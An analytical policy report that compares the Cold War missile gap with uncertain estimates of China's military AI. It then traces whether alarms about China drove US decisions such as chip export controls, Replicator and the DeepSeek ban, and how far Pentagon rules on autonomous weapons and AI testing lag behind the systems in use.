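The best-documented example of such an error began in 1957. In August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a panel of experts, led at first by H. Rowan Gaither, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might have a dangerous ICBM force by 1959. Newspapers soon reported on the panel's secret findings.

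That December, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to ten ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They expected it to have about 100 one year after that, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. They based this on the missile tests they had seen and on how many missiles Soviet factories could make if the leadership gave the program a very high priority, but they had not seen a force like this being built. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, contributed to the overestimate by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

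In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop went further in public, predicting that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, gave a speech that August on the predicted missile gap and used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Eisenhower was skeptical. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of deployed ICBMs. But he could not cite the photographs without admitting to the flights, and the planes had covered only part of the country. The flights ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2. By August the agencies disagreed so much that they gave separate forecasts for mid-1961. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, expected 200 Soviet ICBM launchers. The director of central intelligence expected 150. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for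 money, expected 50.

In the same month, a Corona satellite sent back its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than the U-2s had photographed in four years. In September 1961, after several more missions, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think about four were operational. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a better one. The United States already had several dozen ICBMs, so the gap was in its favor.

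The United States kept building missiles even after Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in an October 1961 speech that American nuclear forces were superior. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman missile and the Polaris missile submarine that spring, before satellites settled the question of a missile gap. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had turned down Air Force requests for many more, while some White House advisers had wanted several hundred fewer. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans.

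Today's fielding gap resembles the missile gap. Analysts again must estimate a force's size from tests, parades and fragmentary documents. China, like Khrushchev's Soviet Union, can gain from looking stronger than it is, and organizations with budgets at stake again interpret evidence that the public cannot check. The most tempting mistake is still the one the agencies made in 1957, when they treated what Soviet factories could build as a guide to what they would build. The Cipher Brief's claim that China can put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow is likewise about what China could do, and the PLA may not have done it.

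The comparison with the missile gap fails for the models themselves, because anyone with enough chips can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, whereas no American laboratory could test a Soviet missile in 1957. The warnings also differ, since American officials now mostly say that the United States is ahead and could lose its lead, while Alsop and Kennedy warned that it was about to fall far behind.

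In other respects, judging the PLA's AI is harder than counting missiles was. A launcher is visible from orbit, but a satellite photograph of a command vehicle does not show whether its software works. Launchers also took years to build, so analysts had time to correct mistakes. An army that already has the vehicles, networks and trained staff can install a better program in a thousand headquarters within days, so an estimate that was too high could become too low within months.

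American forecasters also sometimes underestimated Soviet forces. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a decade of official American forecasts with what the Soviet Union had built since the early 1960s and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Officials who remember only the missile gap could therefore make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real Chinese buildup.

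### What would narrow the uncertainty

Measurements of the capability gap lack a comparison of the models that companies keep private. American companies could let CAISI run its secret tests on their strongest unreleased models, even if the results stayed classified. Chinese companies are unlikely to do the same, but CAISI can test their closed commercial models through the services they sell.

The intelligence agencies could also record, before each major Chinese release, how well they expect the model to perform. Banks asked Hegseth how accurate such predictions are. Comparing them with the results over a few years would show this, and whether the agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate China. Publishing the agencies' disagreements would also help. In 1960 the Army and Navy came closest to the truth, and an average of the forecasts would have hidden how little the agencies knew.

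To learn more about the fielding gap, researchers could look for repeat orders. A unit is unlikely to follow a small experimental purchase with a large order unless the experiment went fairly well. If CSET extended its two collections through 2026 and linked requests to awards and then to later purchases, it could estimate how many of the PLA's experiments turn into equipment. Reports of exercises would also help if they described what went wrong. Satellite images can help a little, because data centers need buildings, power and cooling. A count of the PLA's computing centers would set a rough upper limit on how much AI it can run at once, although the PLA could rent more computing power from civilian companies.

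To measure the gap, the Pentagon would also need the same information about its own forces. It has counted the users of GenAI.mil, but a comparison would require knowing how many units rely on AI in operations and how often the AI is wrong.

Even perfect spying would leave some uncertainty. The PLA has never used these systems against a capable enemy, so its own commanders cannot be sure how well they would work.

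## Whether alarms about China have driven US decisions

US officials cannot measure the fielding gap, but they still have to act on what they believe about it. Since 2017 they have made a series of decisions soon after Chinese advances, though they had often planned these decisions years earlier or had other reasons for them. Many accounts of US policy nonetheless assume that fear of China determines what officials do.

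### What would count as evidence

If officials began work on a measure before an alarm about China, the alarm did not give them the idea. It is much harder to show from timing that an alarm caused a measure, because Congress passes a defense bill every year and China makes military or technological news every month, so almost any provision follows some Chinese advance.

The reasons officials give are useful evidence of why they acted, but officials can cite China even when it did not drive the decision. According to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026), lawmakers in both parties agreed about China even while they fought over the rest of the bill. A sponsor who wants votes will therefore mention China whatever the provision is for. The stated reasons are stronger evidence when officials also gave them in private, or when early drafts show the same concern.

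An alarm about China is also more likely to have driven a measure that addresses it. Officials who fear that Chinese models are catching up, for example, should want to slow those models down, speed up American ones or measure the gap better. But the alarm may have mattered little if a war, a lobbying campaign or a change of president would have led to the same decision anyway.

An alarm can also change the timing of a government's action without changing its content. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that advocates develop proposals long in advance and wait for a crisis to make politicians receptive. Such a decision is reactive only in its timing, because its content was developed before the crisis.

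The table lists the main US decisions since 2017 and how long each came after the event that seems most likely to have prompted it.

| What Washington saw | What it decided | Delay | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI plan, July 20, 2017 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, June 27, 2018 | 342 days | Deliver AI faster and coordinate the Pentagon's projects |
| China's national AI plan, July 20, 2017 | National Security Commission on AI, August 13, 2018 | 389 days | Keep a competitive advantage over other countries |
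| Chinese military use of advanced chips, then drills around Taiwan in August 2022 | Chip export controls, October 7, 2022 | 66 days after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Limit China's military modernization |
| China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops | Replicator drone program, August 28, 2023 | No clear starting date | Match China's mass with cheap drones |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 20, 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 23, 2025 | 184 days | Win a race for "global dominance" |
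| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek ban in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, December 18, 2025 | 332 days | Protect Pentagon and intelligence systems |
| Chinese progress in AI and the war against Iran | Fiscal 2027 defense bills, June to December 2026 | No clear starting date | Deter four adversaries and fix shortages |

### The center and the commission of 2018

The July 2017 plan that set China's 2030 goal for AI covered national defense as well as the economy. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan calls for military and civilian researchers to share their results. It also acknowledges that China lags behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Part of its justification is that those countries already treat AI as a way to protect their national security, so Beijing was itself reacting to others.

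The ambition drew more attention in Washington than the admission did. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) quoted Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, as saying that China was approaching AI "just like the US approached going to the moon". It also reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan had created a center to oversee almost all of the Pentagon's AI work. Bob Work, Shanahan's predecessor, welcomed the center as a "first step in response to Chinese, and to a lesser extent, Russian, plans".

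Work also complained that the center had taken too long to create, because an advisory board had already recommended one. GovAI's *JAIC* dates the recommendation to October 2016, nine months before China published its plan. Shanahan's stated goals, quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), were to speed up the delivery of AI and synchronize the Pentagon's projects. The Pentagon had much to synchronize. Lewis noted that the armed forces did not necessarily keep all the data they collected, or keep it in formats that machine learning could easily use. The Chinese plan probably helped the center's supporters win an argument they had started before China published it.

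The commission looks more like a reaction. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a bill to create it in March 2018, when officials were increasingly worried about a government-led Chinese push, according to *New bill would prepare US for artificial intelligence threat* (Federal Times, 2018). A Democratic and a Republican senator followed with their own bill in May. *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2018) presents it as a way to keep "a competitive advantage over other nations". Congress included the commission in that summer's defense law.

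A commission is a cautious, inexpensive response to alarm. This one could not buy or ban anything, but it gave specialists time to work out what the government could do about Chinese AI. In 2021 it recommended export controls on chips.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's 2030 goal and wrote that the Chinese armed forces were using advanced computing for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear weapons. The bureau skipped a procedure that would have included a public comment period, citing "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". Two months earlier, China had fired missiles into the sea around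 Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. Taken alone, the rule's text and timing make it look like a reaction to a crisis.

*Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives a different history. Work on the equipment controls began during the transition to Joe Biden's presidency. Several of the people involved had proposed such controls while at CSET, and Chris McGuire had led research at the AI commission. They had noticed that China depended on a few foreign suppliers. They had also learned from the first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei that they could use the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. Biden approved the plan by early 2022, months before Pelosi's trip.

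A former official told The Wire China that the drills created an "enabling environment" and added urgency to steps already under way, but denied that the controls were a direct response. Other factors explain the timing at least as well. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly, so Washington decided to go first. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," said Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge.

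Published reports support former officials' account that they planned the chip controls, though officials have a reason to remember themselves as planners. CSET and the commission recommended such controls before the drills. The controls came out seven weeks before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field expected much from language models. They are the best example in the record of anticipatory policy, even though officials justified them as urgent. The drills may have moved the date by a few weeks.

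The preparation for controls on China also proved useful against Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States should not use the planned controls against Russia. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the United States announced sanctions based on the same legal tool. Whatever the sanctions achieved, they are an example of a government having something ready when a shock came, which Chorev and Predd's examples of surprises lacked.

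Later revisions of the controls were more reactive. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that fell outside the limits, and Commerce banned those a year later. In October 2024 news broke that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and new rules for chip factories followed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an "action-reaction dynamic" between the two countries in these years. But many of the revisions were made to close loopholes or stop suspected evasion, rather than in response to Chinese advances in AI.

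### Replicator

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, promising thousands of autonomous drones and vessels, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. She said in a speech, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, that the purpose was to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass". By mass she meant the number of Chinese ships, missiles and soldiers. She did not cite better Chinese AI, and China's fleet and missile forces had been growing for two decades, so no change in China explains why the announcement came in 2023.

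The war in Ukraine also influenced Replicator, the Pentagon's program for small, disposable drones. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's small, disposable 'Replicator' smart drones aim to overwhelm China* reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said Russia, like China, had an advantage in mass before its invasion, and that cheap systems had since proved their worth. Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* reports that she later told a London audience the Pentagon had embraced a trend the war had accelerated. It seems likely that the Pentagon wanted the drones because of China and took the method from Ukraine. Without the war, it might have announced something similar a few years later.

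Hicks also had a domestic purpose. She wanted to speed up a "too-slow shift" from a few expensive weapons to many cheap ones (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023). Hicks and Sherman's own history, *Move Fast and Scale*, presents the program largely as a lesson in how to reform the Pentagon.

Replicator's launch showed some signs of haste. About two months later, the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation opened a hearing by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. By the August 2025 deadline, the program seemed to have fielded hundreds of drones instead of thousands, according to The Washington Times (2025). Citing China had been enough to start the program but not to secure the money to finish it. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the stalled progress to the lack of a permanent home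 and steady funding.

### DeepSeek

R1 came closer to being a surprise. DeepSeek published it as an open-weight model that did about as well on many tests as o1, then one of OpenAI's best. The company had said that the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million in computing time. That figure left out research, salaries and the price of the chips, but it suggested that export controls and huge budgets protected the American lead less than people in Washington had believed. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Specialists had less reason to be surprised, since DeepSeek had shown an early version of its reasoning model in November and published the base model in December.

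Journalists have linked US policy directly to DeepSeek. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, attributes the administration's growing emphasis on China to advances such as DeepSeek's and to China's 2030 goal. The dates complicate this explanation for the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on January 20, his first day in office, as his party's platform had promised. Three days later, before the markets had noticed R1, he signed the order, cited by Abiri, that started work on the plan and gave his advisers 180 days to produce it. There would have been a plan without DeepSeek, and it would have favored lighter regulation.

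DeepSeek may have shaped the contents of the AI Action Plan. The plan encouraged American open-weight models and told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese ones, and both recommendations would have been harder to win support for a year earlier. AI companies also used the alarm about China to make their case. In its March 2025 comments on the plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line Abiri quotes.

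The defense law's ban on DeepSeek came 332 days after R1 appeared on January 20, 2025. Trump signed the law on December 18, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The first committee to finish, the Senate Armed Services Committee, approved its version of the bill on July 9, 170 days after R1 appeared, as Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025) reports. Negotiation and voting took the other 162 days.

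Most of the 332 days between R1's release and the signing of the NDAA were due to the bill's slow schedule, so the delay is weak evidence of how alarmed Congress was. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek within days of the release, and in early February House members introduced a bill to keep it off government devices. If R1 had come out in September, Congress could still have added a ban in the closing negotiations, and the gap would have been about three months.

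The ban addresses one part of the alarm by keeping a Chinese company's software away from Pentagon data. A separate section, described by Kraus, does the same for national security systems in the intelligence agencies. But the January shock was about how good and cheap Chinese models had become, and forbidding American officers to use them doesn't change that. The remedy was familiar to Congress, which had effectively banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from government use in the fiscal 2019 NDAA.

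The rest of the law is weaker evidence of a reaction. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reports that few AI measures made it into the defense bill a year earlier, before R1, and that a planned deal between House and Senate leaders on an AI package fell through. The new law had nearly two dozen AI provisions. DeepSeek may explain some of the increase, but so may the spread of AI through the armed forces and the backlog of proposals that failed in 2024. The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) notes that this backlog included limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Those limits built on an order Biden issued in 2023. Many separate China bills also stalled in 2025, according to ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, which left the NDAA as the main way to pass China measures.

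Congress and the White House also took different approaches to AI in the same year. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that the NDAA, unlike the Action Plan, is "not all gas, no brakes", because it also requires testing and risk management. If fear of China dictated policy, the law and the plan should have been more alike.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator in late 2025, had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. In 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Trimble in *Debrief*, or about 240 times as much. This is by far the largest request for autonomous weapons in the record, and nothing the PLA is publicly known to have done between the two budgets comes close to explaining the increase.

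The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among four adversaries, before Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the committee's most concrete evidence came from American operations in 2026, which had exposed low munitions stocks, limited factory capacity and slow buying of new technology. It recommended about $92 billion more than the discretionary request, for needs that included munitions, drones and defenses against drones. The war against Iran alone could account for many of those needs. The Pentagon can also be slow to spend money after Congress approves it. The committee complained that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time injection of money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

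The policy bills have several causes too. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on June 16 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers as trying to check the Pentagon's power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. These disputes and the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic probably explain the new provisions on autonomous weapons better than anything in China does, since a rival's progress would be an odd reason for Congress to put more limits on US forces.

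The chip provisions are about China, but Washington's own actions may have prompted them. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the same month the White House allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 20 experts and advocates asked congressional leaders for export controls to protect a lead they called real but fragile. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reports that by July supporters had been pushing the three main chip bills for months and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all of them. Congress had already drafted the bills and wanted to stop the president from allowing the chip sales.

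### Decisions that went the other way

Washington loosened some restrictions in 2025 while alarm about China was high, which suggests that alarm does not reliably drive policy. In August, seven months after R1, the administration reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It approved H200 sales in December, the same week that Congress released the bill with the DeepSeek ban. Days earlier, the White House had published a national security strategy without the Biden-era language that cast China as a strategic threat, according to The Hill's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill*.

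A wish to keep China dependent on American chips might explain the sales but not the 15 percent. The Wire China's sources said that controls had become leverage in trade talks, that the National Security Council had lost much of its expert staff, and that Jensen Huang could settle matters directly with the president. Lobbying explains these reversals better than it explains the original controls, which the industry had opposed. In 2022 chip equipment makers hired a well-known lobbyist and sent Congress many letters, and they won enough exceptions to keep a large business in China.

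Invoking China has also failed to get measures through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, with senators of both parties seeking to protect their states' powers. Basumallik and colleagues note that negotiators dropped another attempt to override state laws shortly before the defense bill passed in December.

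In a third case, Trump postponed an order on AI in the spring of 2026 because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. The hacking capabilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos are a likelier reason for the order than fear of China, although Mast connected the two dangers. He argued that a lead of even six days matters because defenders can use it to find and repair security holes before an enemy exploits them.

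In May 2025, Hegseth decided to cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by about half. This case is harder to classify. He was warning about China at the time, and the cut fits the claim that a government in a hurry drops its safeguards. But he said the cut removed redundant work, and he was also reducing headquarters staff elsewhere. Expecting a war with China soon might also have been a reason to keep testing weapons thoroughly.

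### Which decisions were reactive

The DeepSeek ban is the clearest reaction to an alarm about China. Congress would hardly have banned the company without the alarm, since most members had not heard of it before. The 2018 commission is probably the next clearest case. The chip controls and the Pentagon's AI center came from earlier plans, which Chinese actions at most helped to trigger. China was a standing reason for Replicator and the funding that followed it, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran better explain the timing.

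The reactive measures also required little money or sacrifice. The Pentagon loses little by giving up one company's chatbot, and a commission needs only a modest budget. Measures that hurt American companies or cost tens of billions of dollars came after years of preparation or in response to a war. This pattern rests on a handful of well-known cases. Analysts remember decisions that followed a Chinese advance, but nobody keeps a list of the advances Washington ignored, so the record probably makes policy look more reactive than it is.

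The record only weakly supports the claim in the six-step argument for early rules that surprised officials drop safeguards. The clearest case of a skipped procedure is from 2022, when officials did not hold a public comment period on a rule, but they had spent almost two years preparing it.

### Records that would settle the doubtful cases

Researchers could start some of this work now with public documents. They could trace each AI provision in the fiscal 2026 law back to its first draft. This would rule out DeepSeek as the cause of any provision that already existed in 2024 and leave it as a possible cause of those that first appeared between February and July 2025. Comparing the July committee versions with the final text would also show what members added late. Lobbying disclosures could help explain the ban, since American AI companies stood to gain from it.

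Drafts of the Action Plan from before and after January 27, 2025, would show whether DeepSeek changed its contents. For Replicator, the useful records are the first internal proposals and any war games behind them. If staff began planning before Russia invaded Ukraine, the case for China as the main cause would be much stronger. The $54.6 billion request should also have planning scenarios behind it. A budget for a war over Taiwan would include long-range drones and vessels that can cross the Pacific, while one based on the lessons of the Iran war would put more money into interceptors and cheap attack drones for shorter distances.

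Records from Trump's first White House opened to public requests in January 2026, and Biden's will follow in January 2030, but a president can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office. Historians may therefore have to wait until 2037 to read what Biden's advisers told him about China before he approved the chip controls.

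## How far US rules trail the systems in use

US forces keep using AI while officials write the rules for it. How far the rules lag behind use varies widely between types of military AI.

| Kind of military AI | In use | Rule written for it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A few defensive types for decades | Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Policy came before most of the weapons |
| General-purpose models for all staff | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Section 1533, with assessments due January 1, 2028 | About 25 months |
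| Software that helps find targets | Project Maven, begun in 2017 | Guidelines proposed in the House's 2026 draft | Nine years so far |

The law of war and the principles for ethical AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 apply to all three. Individual programs also run their own tests. But general principles do not set a minimum accuracy that software must meet before a unit relies on it.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

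The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon much as the directive does, as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition covers a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it recognizes, but not one that attacks a tank its operator has picked out.

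Before formal development, such a weapon needs approval from the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs another review before forces use it, in which the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, are exempt.

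Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews for an "urgent military need", and drones losing their radio links in a war would clearly qualify.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to send Congress a written, unclassified notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, with any classified details in an annex. This is more than Congress learns about many internal Pentagon decisions, and an official who has to write down a reason may think harder about it.

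But a short war could be over before the notice arrives. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon doesn't have to report an extension. A waiver that officials expected to last 90 days could run for years without a new notice, and the Pentagon's annual reports on autonomous weapons might not list it. They suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver lasts longer than estimated, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

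The directive does not cover software that only gives advice, which is a bigger problem than the waiver. An officer who approves a strike recommended by targeting software is exercising human judgment, even with only a minute to check what the software drew from thousands of records. The House's draft of the fiscal 2027 bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including software for planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A separate bill in Congress covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which could include advisory software.

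A missile strike in the war against Iran may have shown why this matters. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how the strike hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led Maven to the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, the two reviews for autonomous weapons were irrelevant, because the fault was in a database that people had failed to update. A rule for targeting software could have made staff check the age of the data, but it would have helped only if they had time to do so.

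### The clock on Section 1533

Section 1533 of the same law is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a general testing law for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). It assigns model assessment to a team led by the chief digital and AI officer, with members from the services, the combatant commands and the offices that buy equipment. The team must write a framework that sets standards for performance, documentation, testing, ethics and security, as well as guidelines for judging models the Pentagon has not bought yet.

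Congress left every threshold to the team. Basumallik and colleagues see good reasons for this but think Congress should have given more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures". A loose mandate with late deadlines makes it hard for Congress to tell whether the team is on course.

Trump's June 5 order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), set shorter deadlines for related work. Counting everything from December 18, 2025, when the NDAA became law, gives this calendar:

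| Due date | Task | Ordered by | Days after the NDAA became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team | Section 1533 | 165 |
| About September 3, 2026 | Update Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | 259 |
| About October 3, 2026 | Revise purchasing rules for the most advanced models | NSPM-11 | 289 |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the offices that will lead in each field of AI use | Section 1533 | 379 |
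| June 1, 2027 | Complete the assessment framework | Section 1533 | 530 |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Section 1533 | 744 |

Frontier models change much faster than this. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena ranking in March 2026, CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its US model for comparison in April, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka used. By then, 350 days had passed since the NDAA became law, and the team had 180 days left to finish its framework. These models suggest one new leader every three months, but this is only a rough estimate because they come from different rankings. At that rate, about two more will appear before the framework is due and another two or three before the Pentagon has to finish its assessments.

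If vendors and the AI office meet the 30-day target in Hegseth's January memo, a model released in December 2026 would be in use in January 2027. That is five months before the framework is due and almost a year before the deadline for assessing the system that contains the model. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. The law offers a partial remedy by requiring the framework to include "time periods for validating" models, so the team could make approvals expire when a model changes.

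Many systems may never need an assessment. The law requires one only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions, and it exempts systems still only in research or testing. GenAI.mil, with over 1.2 million users, meets the first condition. A planning tool for a headquarters of 300 people would not, and Directive 3000.09 would not cover it either unless it was part of a weapon. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people, so the law could exempt the systems whose faults would do the most damage.

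The deadlines are reasonable in some respects. The team has to compare systems as different as a payroll assistant and a program that recommends targets, and Basumallik and colleagues admit that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time. The Pentagon can also finish early. It must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each task, so members can ask for drafts well before June 2027.

### Buying before testing

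Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon's new purchasing rules are due 241 days before the test framework. The memorandum calls for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate this onboarding with the guidelines the Section 1533 team is writing.

This order of events could matter more than the length of the delay. A contract signed in October 2026 cannot include test requirements that the team completes the following June, but it can allow for them, for example by giving the Pentagon the right to test each new version and see records of what the model did. Otherwise, officials will have to ask the vendor for changes when thousands of people already depend on the product and the Pentagon has less bargaining power.

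Under the memorandum, the new version of Directive 3000.09 should ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and the directive must be reviewed every year. The 2023 update came more than ten years after the original, so annual reviews could shorten the lag considerably. They could also loosen the policy every year, because the memorandum tells the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report.

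Congress has also tried to balance speed and safety. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 law requires a framework to protect AI systems from insiders, tampering and poisoned training data. When the Pentagon applies it to contractors, it must weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect officials guided by the January memo to favor speed, and they want Congress to check those officials' reasoning. The Pentagon had to report on its progress by June 16, 2026.

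### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it approved in June by 18 votes to 9. They mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and add parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

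The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explained in more detail what it requires of a system. Human operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and shut it down. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, provide enough data for operators to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The record-keeping requirement may be the hardest to meet, since a neural network does not produce a readable reason for each decision. A record of its inputs and outputs would still help investigators after a mistake.

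The framework would write the directive's reviews into law and add requirements for testing. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Airlines and regulators have long studied near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The same approach could improve targeting software if units reported honestly, but they are less likely to if a report can lead to a program losing its funding.

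The committee also banned AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not do so. A program could still recommend targets to a president with only minutes to decide.

Along with these rules, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The framework is a fairly good example of what supporters of early rules want. Kelly still voted against the whole bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency about the war with Iran.

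Kelly's amendment would put the requirement of human judgment in statute, so the president could not remove it by memorandum. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override NSPM-11 by keeping humans in the process that leads to a strike. That is true only in a limited sense, because under the usual reading of "human judgment," a human can decide to deploy a weapon and then let it choose its own targets.

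The Pentagon's strongest practical objection would be that nobody can supervise a drone or call it back once an enemy jams its radio link. A strict reading of the Senate text would keep such drones out of the situations where they are most useful, though under a looser reading, a timer that makes the drone land or destroy itself might be enough. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee also did not address the directive's existing waiver. Unless the statute includes an exception, this omission could make a large change by ending the deputy secretary's power to waive these requirements in an emergency.

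The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its own policy and include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The part written by the House Armed Services Committee's cyber and technology subcommittee also included a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Both chambers wanted some form of incident reporting, which made it one of the easier subjects for a compromise. According to Just Security, important gaps in the protection of civilians remained despite the senators' efforts.

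### The December text and the testing office

The Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on December 8, 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate both released versions that day. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated text keeps all, part or none of the Senate framework.

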